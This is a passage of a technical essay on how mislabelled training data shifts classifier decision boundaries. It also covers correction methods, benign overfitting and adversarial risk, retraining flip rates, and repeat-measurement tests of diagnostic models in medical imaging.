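Oyen and colleagues also used a small neural network and simulated classes to compare label errors in different places. The most harmful errors were farthest from the true boundaries, where the label was swapped for the next most likely class. These lowered accuracy markedly even with 10% or 20% of labels wrong. Errors near the boundaries did less harm, because cases on both sides could be mislabelled and such errors largely cancel. The last row of the table shows a different result because the errors in the table all go one way.

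Wrong labels far from the boundary change the classifier's answer only if they make up more than half of the labels in the area. They then create a new decision region inside another class's territory. For an irreversible decision, this is the more dangerous failure, because the classifier gets cases wrong that should have been easy. In the bell-curve example, predicting 0 around x = 3 would be wrong 98% of the time.

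Deliberate tampering is harder to withstand than careless annotation, especially if the attacker can change the features of training cases as well as their labels. Diochnos presents a proof by Kearns and Li that if such an attacker controls a share ε/(1+ε) of the training cases, no program can guarantee a true error rate below ε. For a target error rate of 5%, that share is 4.8%. The attacker picks two rules that differ only on a rare kind of case and adds counterexamples until both labels are equally common for those cases, so no amount of data can reveal which rule is right.

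### Methods that miss the predicted boundary

The formulas give the point where the noisy posterior crosses one half, but a particular program may put its boundary elsewhere. The simple program from the first section puts it halfway between the averages of the two labelled groups. If annotators label 20% of class 1 as 0, the average of the group labelled 0 rises to 0.33 and the program's boundary moves to 1.17, whereas the formulas give 1.26.

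Statisticians call a method consistent if its error rate approaches the Bayes error as the training set grows. Cannings and colleagues prove that two popular methods remain consistent under any noise that leaves the best answers unchanged, subject to some technical conditions. One is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the k training cases most similar to the new one. The number k must grow with the training set, but more slowly, so that wrong votes average out. The other is the support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. The proof covers a flexible version that can produce curved boundaries, and it requires features with a limited range.

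For nearest neighbours, uniform noise multiplies the part of the excess error due to chance in the sample by 1/(1-2r)², the same factor as before. Noise can also help, for example when annotators judge borderline cases by appearance. They then label a healthy patient who looks ill as "ill", which is the best answer for patients who look like that. In one setting with five features, the theory predicts 8% less excess error than with perfect labels. But such labels push the noisy posterior near the boundary further from one half than the true posterior, so the classifier would be overconfident in borderline cases.

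Linear discriminant analysis is usually not consistent when some labels are wrong. It assumes that each class follows a bell curve, estimates the two averages, a common spread and the class sizes from the labels, and calculates the best boundary for those estimates. Wrong labels make each labelled group a mixture of two bell curves, so all the estimates are off. The errors cancel if the classes are equally common. Otherwise, the boundary keeps its direction but ends up in the wrong position, except at one distance between the classes.

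Cannings and colleagues simulate a problem equivalent to the bell-curve example, in which class 1 makes up one case in ten and 30% of the labels in each class are wrong. The best boundary is at 2.10, and nearest neighbours and support vector machines approach its error rate of 7.0%. By the paper's formula, discriminant analysis instead converges to a boundary at 3.02 as the data grows. That boundary misses 84% of class 1, compared with 54% for the best boundary, although its total error is only slightly higher, at 8.6%.

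Boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up many simple weighted rules, can fail even more badly. Most versions choose the weights by minimising a convex loss, a smooth penalty that keeps growing as the score contradicts the label more strongly. *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proves that for every booster of this kind and every uniform noise rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset on which the booster does no better than guessing, even though some combination of the same rules classifies every case correctly.

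A small version of their construction shows what goes wrong. Class 1 has one case at (1, 0), one at (0.02, 0.1) and two at (0.02, -0.02). Class 0 has the same cases with the signs of both coordinates reversed. The classifier answers 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is positive, and weights of 1 and 0 get every case right. Suppose there are unlimited copies of each case and 10% of the labels are wrong. Minimising the logistic regression loss then gives weights of 2.45 and 9.27. The two cases at (0.02, -0.02) now score -0.14, so the classifier answers 0 for them. It also gets their class 0 counterparts wrong, so it fails on half of all cases.

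With correct labels, the learner could have raised both weights until it classified every case correctly by a comfortable margin. The mislabelled copies of (1, 0) prevent this, because their penalty grows with each increase in w1. The learner can then improve the other scores only by raising w2, which raises the score at (0.02, 0.1) five times as much as it lowers the score of each of the two cases at (0.02, -0.02).

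This is consistent with the ranking result, which concerns the number of errors. The perfect weights disagree with 10% of the noisy labels and the fitted weights with 50%, as the formula predicts (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5). A learner that minimised disagreements would choose the perfect weights, but for some kinds of rule, finding the minimum takes too much computation, so learners usually minimise a convex loss instead. The failure also depends on the rules being too limited to match the noisy posterior at every point, which is why a flexible support vector machine can remain consistent while minimising a convex loss.

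Some losses do keep the ranking. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) discusses symmetric losses, whose values for all possible labels add up to a constant C. With two classes and uniform noise, the average loss becomes (1-r)L + r(C-L), or (1-2r)L + rC, a straight line like the one for error rates. The absolute difference between the predicted probability and the label is symmetric. A prediction of 90% gives a loss of 0.1 if the label is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0, and the two losses add up to 1 for any prediction. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural networks, is not symmetric because it grows without limit as the predicted probability of the given label approaches 0. The absolute difference is hard to optimise in practice, so researchers have proposed many compromises between it and cross-entropy.

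### Correcting for known error rates

If an audit has measured a and b, the learner can allow for them. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues replace the loss with one whose average over the labelling errors equals the loss on the true label. Let L1 be the loss of a prediction if the true class is 1, and L0 the loss if it is 0. Then

corrected loss for a case labelled 1 = [(1-b)L1 - aL0] / (1-a-b)

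corrected loss for a case labelled 0 = [(1-a)L0 - bL1] / (1-a-b)

A true class 1 case gets the first loss with probability 1-a and the second with probability a. On average, the L0 terms cancel and exactly L1 remains. If a is 20% and b is zero, a case labelled 0 keeps its ordinary loss, L0, and a case labelled 1 gets 1.25L1 - 0.25L0. Among 100 ill patients, 80 have the right label, and their negative L0 terms cancel the loss from the 20 mislabelled as healthy.

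The minus signs have a cost. The corrected loss can be negative, and it fluctuates more from sample to sample as a+b approaches 1. With a model that outputs good probabilities, it is simpler to train on the noisy labels as they are and correct afterwards:

p = (noisy posterior - b) / (1-a-b)

Equivalently, one can leave the probabilities unchanged and move the threshold from 1/2 to 1/2 - (a-b)/2. In the example, the new threshold is 0.4, which the noisy posterior of 0.8p reaches at x = 1.

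Both methods depend on the assumed rates. If the true a is 20% and the analyst assumes 10%, the boundary moves to 1.13, halfway between the uncorrected 1.26 and the best boundary, 1.00. Assuming 30% puts it at 0.87. Assuming 40% puts it at 0.74, as far from the best boundary as the uncorrected one but on the other side. An audit of ordinary size is accurate enough to avoid errors this large. Relabelling 400 random patients, about 200 of them ill, would give a 95% interval for a of roughly 14% to 26%, and the corrected boundary would then lie between 0.93 and 1.07.

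Zhu, Zhang and Ren allow for this remaining uncertainty in their method, which combines a large set of noisy labels with a small set checked by experts. They assign a corrected label only if the estimated noisy posterior is further from the shifted threshold than a safety margin. To be safe, the margin has to exceed the error in the estimated posterior plus half the combined errors in the two rates. A case inside the margin goes to an expert, or gets a provisional label that is drawn at random according to its estimated probability and redrawn in every round of training. With the audit of 400 patients and no other source of error, about 3% of all cases would fall inside the margin.

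Correcting for the wrong pattern of noise can add new errors. In the last row of the table, annotators mislabel half of class 1 between 1 and 1.5, so a is 7.5% over the whole class. An analyst who assumes that this rate applies everywhere would lower the threshold to 46%, which is far too little to recover the cases between 1 and 1.5, so the boundary at 1.5 stays. But the lower threshold also makes the classifier predict 1 between 0.92 and 1, where the labels were right. Its predictions now go from 0 to 1, back to 0, and then to 1 again as x increases. Correcting this kind of error requires rates that vary with x, and estimating those takes many more relabelled cases around the boundary.

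### Leaving the errors in

Given these difficulties, it can be reasonable to leave the noise uncorrected. Uniform noise needs no correction, and Cannings and colleagues show that developers can even tune a model on the noisy labels without adjustment. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues consider noise that changes the best answer on a share ε of cases. They prove that with two classes, no method that uses only noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2. Ignoring the noise and picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels gives an excess error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. More complex methods that use the same labels can therefore improve little on the worst case. This limit does not apply to loss correction with error rates from an audit, because those rates are extra information.

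In practice, they advise taking a network that learned to represent images without the noisy labels, keeping its features fixed, and fitting a simple linear classifier to them as if every label were right. They tested this on the human labels of CIFAR-10N and of CIFAR-100N, a similar set with 100 classes. On the worst version of CIFAR-10N, where 40% of the labels are wrong, the linear classifier reached 95.7% accuracy, slightly below the 96.3% of the best specialised method. On CIFAR-100N it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best specialised method tested.

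Much of that lead probably comes from the features, which a large model had learned from other images, so the comparison doesn't show that ignoring noise beats correcting it. It does show that good features make heavy noise much less harmful. When features separate the classes well, few cases have posteriors near one half, and by the formulas above, only a large imbalance in the errors can change the answer for the rest. A linear classifier also has too little flexibility to fit individual wrong labels. Training the whole network on the noisy labels removed this protection, and its accuracy fell as the noise increased. Hu and Ma report similar trouble with two losses designed to resist noise. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with these losses rose quickly, then levelled off or fell as the network began to fit the wrong labels.

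Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues also compared a classifier trained on the noisy labels in the worst version of CIFAR-10N with one trained on the clean labels. They estimated that the human errors change the best answer in no more than about 4% of cases. In the bell-curve example with 20% of class 1 mislabelled, the share is 6.2%. These cases all lie between x = 1 and x = 1.26, and more labels from the same annotators would not reduce their share.

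## Checking what happens when a flexible model fits the wrong labels

The boundary formulas assume that the model averages over the labels near each point. A model flexible enough to reproduce every training label does not do this, so a single wrong label can create a separate decision region far from the true boundary.

### A wrong region around each wrong label

The simplest model of this kind is a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the label of the closest training case. Suppose 1,000 training cases lie at random along a line. All belong to class 0, but annotators have labelled 5% of them 1. A correct classifier would have one decision region, covering the whole line. The nearest-neighbour rule predicts 1 around every mislabelled case, as far as the midpoint to the next case on either side. Because a few of the 50 mislabelled cases are next to each other, they produce about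 48 wrong regions, which together cover about 5% of the line.

Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. A majority vote among the five nearest cases does not interpolate. Its error rate is about 0.1%, because at least three of the five labels must be wrong to change the answer.

More data from the same annotators do not lower the error rate of the single-neighbour rule, and they bring the wrong regions closer to everything else:

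| Training cases | Wrong regions | Error rate | New cases within 1% of the line's length of a mislabelled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 475 | 5% | over 99.9% |

Class overlap causes similar problems even when every label is correct. In the bell-curve example, a healthy patient with a reading of 1.8 is correctly labelled, but copying that label to the next patient with the same reading gives the less likely answer. With unlimited correctly labelled data, the single-neighbour rule is wrong 22.5% of the time, compared with 15.9% for the best boundary. Two such rules trained on separate samples also give different answers in 22.5% of cases. If one label in ten is wrong, the single-neighbour rule's error rate rises to 28.0%.

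Predictions for easy cases, far from the true boundary, are stable only if the model has no other boundaries near them. At x = 3, a classifier with a single boundary near 1 practically always predicts 1. With 10% of labels wrong, the single-neighbour rule predicts 0 there for 11.4% of training sets.

### Double descent and fragmentation

Neural networks can also interpolate, even when the training labels are assigned at random, as *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) notes. Experiments show a pattern called double descent. As a network gains parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its error on new cases first falls, then rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network becomes able to fit all its training labels. Beyond that size, networks can improve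 as they grow, even though they fit the wrong labels. Wrong labels make the peak higher.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, examined how decision regions change along this curve. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs at different widths. Width is the number of pattern detectors in the first layers, which is 64 in the standard network. They trained one set of networks on the original labels. For the other set, they replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones and kept the same errors in every run. Each network went through the training data 4,000 times, and the test labels were unaltered.

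With the noisy labels, test error reached a low point at width 4, peaked at about width 10, and then fell again as the width increased to 64.

Nobody can draw the decision regions of a network whose input has thousands of dimensions, so Somepalli and colleagues looked at flat slices. They picked three training images at random and took the plane that passes through them, on which every point is a blend of the three. They then recorded the network's answer at 2,500 points of the plane. A slice through random pixels would have been uninformative, because networks give nearly constant answers far from real images. The slices provide two scores:

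- The fragmentation score is the number of connected decision regions in a plane, averaged over 1,000 planes.
- The reproducibility score is the share of points at which two separately trained networks give the same answer, averaged over 500 planes.

Two standard ResNet-18s trained on the original labels had a reproducibility score of about 84%, although each classified 95% of the test images correctly. The score is better suited to comparing networks than to estimating how often their decisions would differ on real images, because most points on the planes are blends that no camera would produce.

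With noisy labels, fragmentation peaked sharply near width 10, and reproducibility dropped at the same width. The extra regions were therefore largely accidental, because training from another random starting point put them elsewhere. At width 4 there were few regions, but the network fitted the data poorly. By width 20 much of the fragmentation had gone, and at width 64 the regions were smooth and similar from run to run. With the original labels, fragmentation rose a little near width 7 and reproducibility fell slightly, but these changes were too small to produce a peak in test error.

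A network that reproduces a wrong label must give the wrong answer at that image and probably around it. The error might peak because test images fall into these islands, or because the network oscillates between classes where no training label requires it. Somepalli and colleagues argue that the oscillations matter more. The wide networks fitted almost all the wrong labels with far fewer regions, so most of the regions at width 10 were not needed to fit the labels. They also measured how far one can move from an image in a random direction before the network's answer changes. From width 10 upwards this distance grew, even for mislabelled images alone. The islands were therefore expanding while the test error fell, the opposite of what one would expect if islands caused the peak.

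This is good evidence about the peak, but it doesn't show that the islands are harmless. A mislabelled image sat just inside the edge of its wrong region at width 10, but in the middle of a larger one at width 64. A wide network can therefore look smooth and have a low error rate while still giving confident wrong answers around mislabelled images.

In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a simpler image network, 10% wrong labels and three random starting points for each network width. They averaged fragmentation over 500 planes, each through three images of the same class. Fragmentation again rose and fell with test error, and the wrong labels made this pattern stronger. The pattern also appeared in the network's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, but was weaker in the deeper ones.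 During training, fragmentation began very low and then followed the error on held-out images.

The same team asked whether fragmentation could predict how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. On a public benchmark of trained networks, the number of regions was a moderate predictor. The share of each plane assigned to classes that none of the three images belonged to was a better one, ranking second among the six measures compared on the benchmark's test tasks. Nobody yet knows what makes the regions break up, but Mouton and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that the network's weights grow too large.

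### Low average error and nearby wrong answers

Interpolation has gained a good reputation because of the second descent. In 2020, Peter Bartlett and colleagues introduced the term "benign overfitting" for models that fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict new cases almost as well as possible. The claim concerns average error on ordinary cases and leaves open how close those cases lie to inputs the model would get wrong.

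Adversarial risk is the share of cases for which some change to the features, of at most a stated distance d, gives an answer that differs from the case's true class. The name comes from attackers who search for such changes. Random sensor error is less likely than an attacker to produce the worst change, and a later section covers the effect of that error.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, built a small test from two handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to the pixels of one digit or the other, swapped some of the labels, and trained a network until it fitted all the labels. At one level of pixel noise, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of label error rates, while adversarial error rose steeply. Most of the successful attacks produced images that the network represented much like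 mislabelled training images of the opposite class. On the full MNIST set of digits, adversarial error also grew much faster than test error as the researchers randomised more labels.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove that enough noisy data make this unavoidable. Their theorem assumes two classes that don't overlap and uniform label noise at rate r. Let N be the covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius d/2 that together contain all possible inputs. If the number of training cases n satisfies

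n ≥ (8N/r) ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1-δ, every classifier that interpolates the data has an adversarial risk of at least one quarter. It makes no difference what kind of model it is or how anyone trained it.

The proof has three steps.

1. One of the classes accounts for at least half of all cases. Cover it with N balls and drop every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the class. The dropped balls together hold less than half of the class, so the remaining ones hold at least half of it, or a quarter of all cases.
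2. A training case from this class has a probability of at least r/(2N) of landing in a given remaining ball with a wrong label. With n as large as the formula requires, it is very likely that every remaining ball contains at least one mislabelled case.
3. An interpolating classifier gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled case. Any two points in a ball of radius d/2 are at most d apart, so every case in the remaining balls is within d of a wrong answer.

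When d is 1% of the line's length, the covering number is 100. With 5% of labels wrong and δ at 5%, the theorem then requires about 133,000 training cases. In the table, 1,000 training cases are enough to put 63% of cases within d of a mislabelled one, so the theorem's requirement is very conservative even here.

The theorem is useless as a practical guide for images because the covering number grows exponentially with the number of features, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the theorem would need about 10^784 training images if each pixel may change by a fifth of its brightness range, whereas the real effect appears with 50,000. They also prove that no theorem covering all classifiers and all data could do fundamentally better. In a space with many dimensions, training cases can lie so far apart that a classifier could give the wrong answer at the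 mislabelled points and the right answer everywhere else. Such a classifier interpolates and still has a very low adversarial risk.

Real networks must therefore be vulnerable partly because of how they fit wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks spread a wrong label over a wider area than interpolation requires, and they construct a two-dimensional example in which a class of rules does this. The growing islands that Somepalli and colleagues found in wide networks are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

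*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by calculation for linear regression, a simpler type of model that predicts a number. The model has more parameters than training cases, and the method picks the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, and unless the noise is very small, the ordinary error shrinks to zero as data accumulate while the adversarial error grows without limit. Fitting the noise makes the weights large in total but spreads them over directions in which ordinary cases hardly vary, so they add little error on ordinary cases but can add a lot when an input is deliberately changed in those directions. Without noise in the training data, the same method stays robust. Hao and Zhang also show that, under an additional condition, penalising large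 weights cannot make both kinds of error small at once. They extend the main result to an idealised two-layer neural network, but neither model is a classifier used in practice.

The effect also depends on where the wrong labels come from. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit every human label in versions of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N with about 9% and 40% of labels wrong, and compared them with networks trained on the same number of uniformly random errors. The human errors reduced robustness less on both datasets. On CIFAR-10N, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

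A likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images. The mislabelled photographs had higher memorisation scores, meaning that a network was unlikely to classify them correctly unless it had trained on them. A wrong label on an isolated image affects few other cases. Uniform errors also affect typical images, which have many neighbours. Paleka and Sanyal prove that uniform errors are nearly as harmful as errors placed by an attacker if there is somewhat more data and the permitted change is twice as large.

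Experiments with artificial uniform noise therefore probably exaggerate the danger from ordinary annotation mistakes. But the remaining danger is likely to be concentrated in unusual cases, such as patients with a rare form of a disease, and these have little effect on an average over the test set.

### What wrong labels change inside a network

If wrong labels damage only the last step of a network's calculation, developers might repair the network by refitting that step with checked labels. Damage throughout the network would be harder to undo.

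Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared networks trained with and without wrong labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A network turns each image into a list of numbers at every layer, and two images with similar lists are neighbours in that layer. The researchers checked whether each image's nearest neighbour in one network was also close to it in another. In very wide networks, the neighbours in the last hidden layer were almost the same with moderate label noise as without it. But the class scores calculated from that layer changed, and the networks trained with noise made more mistakes on new images.

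Most of the damage is therefore in the final layer, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a simple linear classifier on good, fixed features performs well despite noisy labels. However, the networks were small by current standards, and entirely random labels did harm the hidden layers. Some useful information may remain even then. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* cites work from 2026 in which networks that had memorised shuffled labels kept information about the true classes in their internal layers.

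Wrong labels can nevertheless affect a network's hidden layers before they affect its predictions. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026), Sun, Mo and colleagues treated a ResNet-18's internal representations of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images as points and joined those closer than some threshold. As the threshold grows, loops form and later fill in. Sun, Mo and colleagues added up the range of thresholds over which each loop lasted. They detected no difference in this total between correctly labelled and mislabelled images after 10 passes through the data, but after 50 passes it was 29% to 37% higher for the mislabelled images, depending on the amount of noise.

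At that stage the network gave only 7% to 11% of the mislabelled images their wrong label and still gave 71% to 79% their original label. A developer who looked only at its predictions would have concluded that the network was mostly ignoring the errors.

The meaning of the loops is less clear. When Sun and colleagues compared each group with random points that had the same spread within each class, the difference between the groups disappeared, so a simpler change in the spread of the points could explain that difference. The average size of the internal numbers was also a better guide to the amount of noise than the loops. Both measures describe groups of images and can't identify an individual wrong label.

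### Practical checks on a trained model

The most direct check uses an audit of the labels. Developers count how often the model reproduces the wrong label on training cases that the audit found to be mislabeled. If there has been no audit, they can change a few labels at random in a trial run and count how often the model reproduces the changed labels.

Overall training error is also informative. In the bell-curve example with 10% of labels wrong, the best boundary disagrees with 22.7% of the training labels, so a model with a training error of 2% must have fitted many accidents. But a low count of reproduced errors is weaker evidence than it seems, because of the internal changes that Sun and colleagues found. This count also misses wrong labels that the audit overlooked. If annotators consistently make the same mistake, the model can learn it as a general rule, which moves the boundary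 without creating islands.

Developers can also stop training before the model fits the wrong labels. *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work that networks often learn simple patterns first and memorise mislabelled examples later. In the test with two digits, the network had a fairly good boundary after 20 training steps and was much harder to attack than after 160, when it had fitted all the noise. Developers usually stop when the error on held-out cases begins to rise. If the same annotators labelled those cases, one-sided errors can make this rule select the wrong boundary.

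Stopping early can also leave rare cases unlearned, since a correctly labelled but unusual example is hard to distinguish from a mislabelled one during training. Sanyal and colleagues observed the same problem with adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately distorted inputs. On MNIST with 15% of the labels randomised, the method left 997 training images unfitted, 994 of which had randomised labels, but it still fitted most of the thousands of randomised labels. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, it failed to fit rare images with correct labels, and the network then misclassified similar test images. Test accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.8% with mild distortions and to 81.6% with strong ones.

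Developers can train networks of several widths and avoid the range where held-out error or fragmentation rises, because networks near the peak are less accurate and less reproducible. They can't find this range by looking for the narrowest network with zero training error. In the experiment by Somepalli and colleagues, the networks at the peak, width 10, had not yet fitted all the wrong labels. The range also shifts with the amount of data and the length of training, so a width that worked on one dataset may be a poor choice for a larger one. Making the network much wider than the peak width removes most of the unnecessary regions, but a very wide network still fits nearly all the wrong labels.

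Finally, the developers can train the model again from different random starting points and measure the flip rate after retraining. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, did this with ten networks per setting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 20% of labels wrong, the flip rate and the test error followed similar curves during training. On CIFAR-10, the flip rate clearly fell, rose and fell again. Stopping training when the error first rises may therefore miss a later fall.

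The flip rate needs no labels, and it sets a minimum for the error rate. When two binary classifiers disagree about a case, one of them is wrong. If D is the share of cases on which two retrained models disagree, and the average error rate is no more than one half, Lei and colleagues prove that

average error rate ≥ (1 - √(1-2D)) / 2

A flip rate of 20% therefore implies an average error rate of at least 11.3%. A flip rate of zero does not show that the models are accurate, because they may all make the same mistakes. They share their training labels, so one-sided errors that move the boundary from 1.00 to 1.26 will do so in every run. The nearest-neighbour rule on the line has no random starting point, so it produces the same 48 wrong regions every time. To expose these regions, the developers have to draw a new sample of training cases or have the old ones relabelled.

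## Testing whether the answer changes when the same object is measured again

A repeat-measurement test changes the readings and keeps the classifier fixed, the reverse of retraining. Developers have each object in a sample measured at least twice under the conditions of actual use and count how often the classifier's answer changes. They can calculate this flip rate after re-measurement without labels.

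### Repeat readings in the bell-curve example

As the first section showed, a random sensor error with standard deviation 0.5 raises the error rate only from 15.9% to 18.6%. But if we measure every patient twice, about 13.5% get a different answer the second time.

For a patient whose true level is x, a reading falls above the boundary at 1 with probability q = Φ((x-1)/0.5), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Two independent readings fall on opposite sides of the boundary with probability 2q(1-q).

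| True level x | Distance to the boundary, in sensor errors | Chance that one reading gives the answer 1 | Chance that two readings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 2 | 98% | 4% |
| 3.0 | 4 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

Most of this instability does not show up in accuracy. Both readings give the right answer for 74.7% of patients and the wrong one for 11.8%. For the remaining 13.5%, only one reading is right, and it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so two rounds of testing would have the same accuracy.

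Published flip rates depend on what the researchers compared and how many readings they took. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) define robustness to random noise by comparing an original input with a noisy copy. That comparison would give a rate of only 9.6% in the example, because one of the two values is exact. For a patient at 1.5, two readings have a 27% chance of giving conflicting answers, and five readings have a 58% chance.

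### Planning the test

The second measurement should redo every step that would vary in use. For a photograph, that means putting the camera down, repositioning the patient and perhaps changing the operator. The two measurements should be close enough in time that the object hasn't changed. With 400 objects and a true flip rate of 13.5%, the estimated flip rate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. As with label audits, it helps to draw extra objects from near the boundary and weight them by their true share.

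Before taking new measurements, developers should run the stored ones through the software twice, because some systems change their answers without any new input. *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images* reports that a commercial system changed its result for 7 of 398 stored images when it analyzed the same image again. Language models that interpret images can be far less consistent. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Gates for Multimodal Large Language Models in Dental Image Interpretation*, two runs always agreed on which side of the mouth a tooth was on. They agreed on the tooth's relationship to nearby anatomy in 92.5% of cases with one prompt but only 52.5% with another.

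If several instruments are in use, the same objects should be measured with all of them. The *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* protocol describes such a test for prostate biopsies. The researchers have 287 slides scanned on five different scanners and will report the share of conflicting answers for each pair of scanners.

Developers should then plot the flip rate against the distance to the boundary. With a real model, they usually have to use the distance between its score and the decision threshold instead. A third reading, not used to count the flips, gives a fairer position for each case than the average score of the two readings, which can mislead. If one photograph scores 0.01 and the other 0.98, the average is close to a threshold of 0.5, although neither score was near it. If flips appear far from the threshold,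 the model probably has other boundaries near those cases, or its scores are overconfident.

### Random noise and the nearest wrong answer

Noise in each of a photograph's thousands of features can push the photograph in a different direction. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compare random noise with the worst-case distortion, the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. They prove that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, random noise typically has to be about √d times as large as the worst-case distortion to change the answer, where d is the number of features. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 colour values each, the factor is about 55.

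Only the perpendicular part of a movement brings an input closer to a flat boundary. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d in any given direction, so most of the noise moves the input parallel to the boundary.

The factor shrinks if the noise is only partly random. If an attacker can choose the worst change, but only among combinations of m random directions, the factor is about √(d/m), or about 10 when m is 1% of d.

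The "nearly flat" condition is strict. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For purely random noise, their proof applies only when the radius of this ball is more than 5d times the distance from the input to the boundary, which is over 15,000 times for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Their estimates still closely matched the behaviour of several deep networks, which suggests that the boundaries near ordinary images are fairly flat in most directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that the boundary can be sharply curved in some slices through a network's input space and flat in others.

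Having many features does not protect a classifier from sensor noise. Noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the distance to a flat boundary to cross it, where d is the number of pixels. But if each pixel has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the total length of the noise is about σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel. The chance of crossing the boundary is Φ(-distance/σ), the same as with a single feature. The factor √d also assumes that errors are independent from pixel to pixel. A wrong exposure changes all the pixels together, and this may move the image straight toward the boundary.

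Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use the same formula in reverse in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, then

distance to the nearest error = -σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With 1% errors at a noise level of 0.1, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph is 5.54 away from the original, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the copies that revealed it.

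Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified it 1% of the time, then used an attack program to search for the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The prediction was least accurate for a network trained on deliberately distorted images, where the nearest errors were further away than predicted.

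The agreement holds for typical images but can fail badly for individual ones. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at a noise level of 0.08. The formula predicted the nearest error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for a "miniature poodle" error found one at 0.189. But a search that allowed any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, which the classifier labeled "indri", a kind of lemur.

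If a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, and μ is less than one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within -σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. This limit applies to the noisy copies, and the clean image may be further from an error. It is also only a maximum distance, so errors can be much closer.

Errors in noise are therefore good evidence that wrong answers lie nearby, but their absence is weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 noisy copies all keep the same answer, the true flip rate is probably below 0.3%, and with a flat boundary the nearest change of answer would be at least 2.7σ away. A small region around a mislabelled training image could be much closer and still take up so little space that random noise never hits it. (Randomized smoothing, which a later section covers, can turn answers under noise into a proof, but it does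 so for a modified classifier.)

### Repeat photographs of the same patient

The best evidence on real flip rates comes from medicine, where staff often take several pictures in one visit. In *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022) used 3,509 cervical screening photographs of 1,760 patients, most of whom had two from the same session. A network that separated normal from precancerous or cancerous cases was right 73% of the time and changed its answer between photographs for 23% of patients. For one patient with precancerous changes, it scored one photograph 0.01 and another 0.98.

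Monte Carlo dropout repeats the calculation with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off and averages the results. With 50 repetitions, it reduced the flip rate to 13% and raised accuracy slightly, to 75%. Repetitions beyond about 20 made no further difference. The range of scores stayed about the same, so the method did not just pull every score towards the middle. Much of the original instability therefore came from the network and could be removed without a better camera.

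The study also covers knees, breasts and eyes, but those results are less useful here because the second knee image was a mirrored copy of the first, and the breast and eye images showed different views. Lemay and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences between similar models may be due to chance.

A model with three possible answers changes its answer more often, but many of the changes are less serious. For a screening program in Zambia, *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy* gives the results for 920 women who each had two usable photographs from the same phone model and visit:

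| First photograph | Second: normal | Second: indeterminate | Second: precancer or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 377 | 67 | 15 |
| Indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 |
| Precancer or worse | 8 | 19 | 170 |

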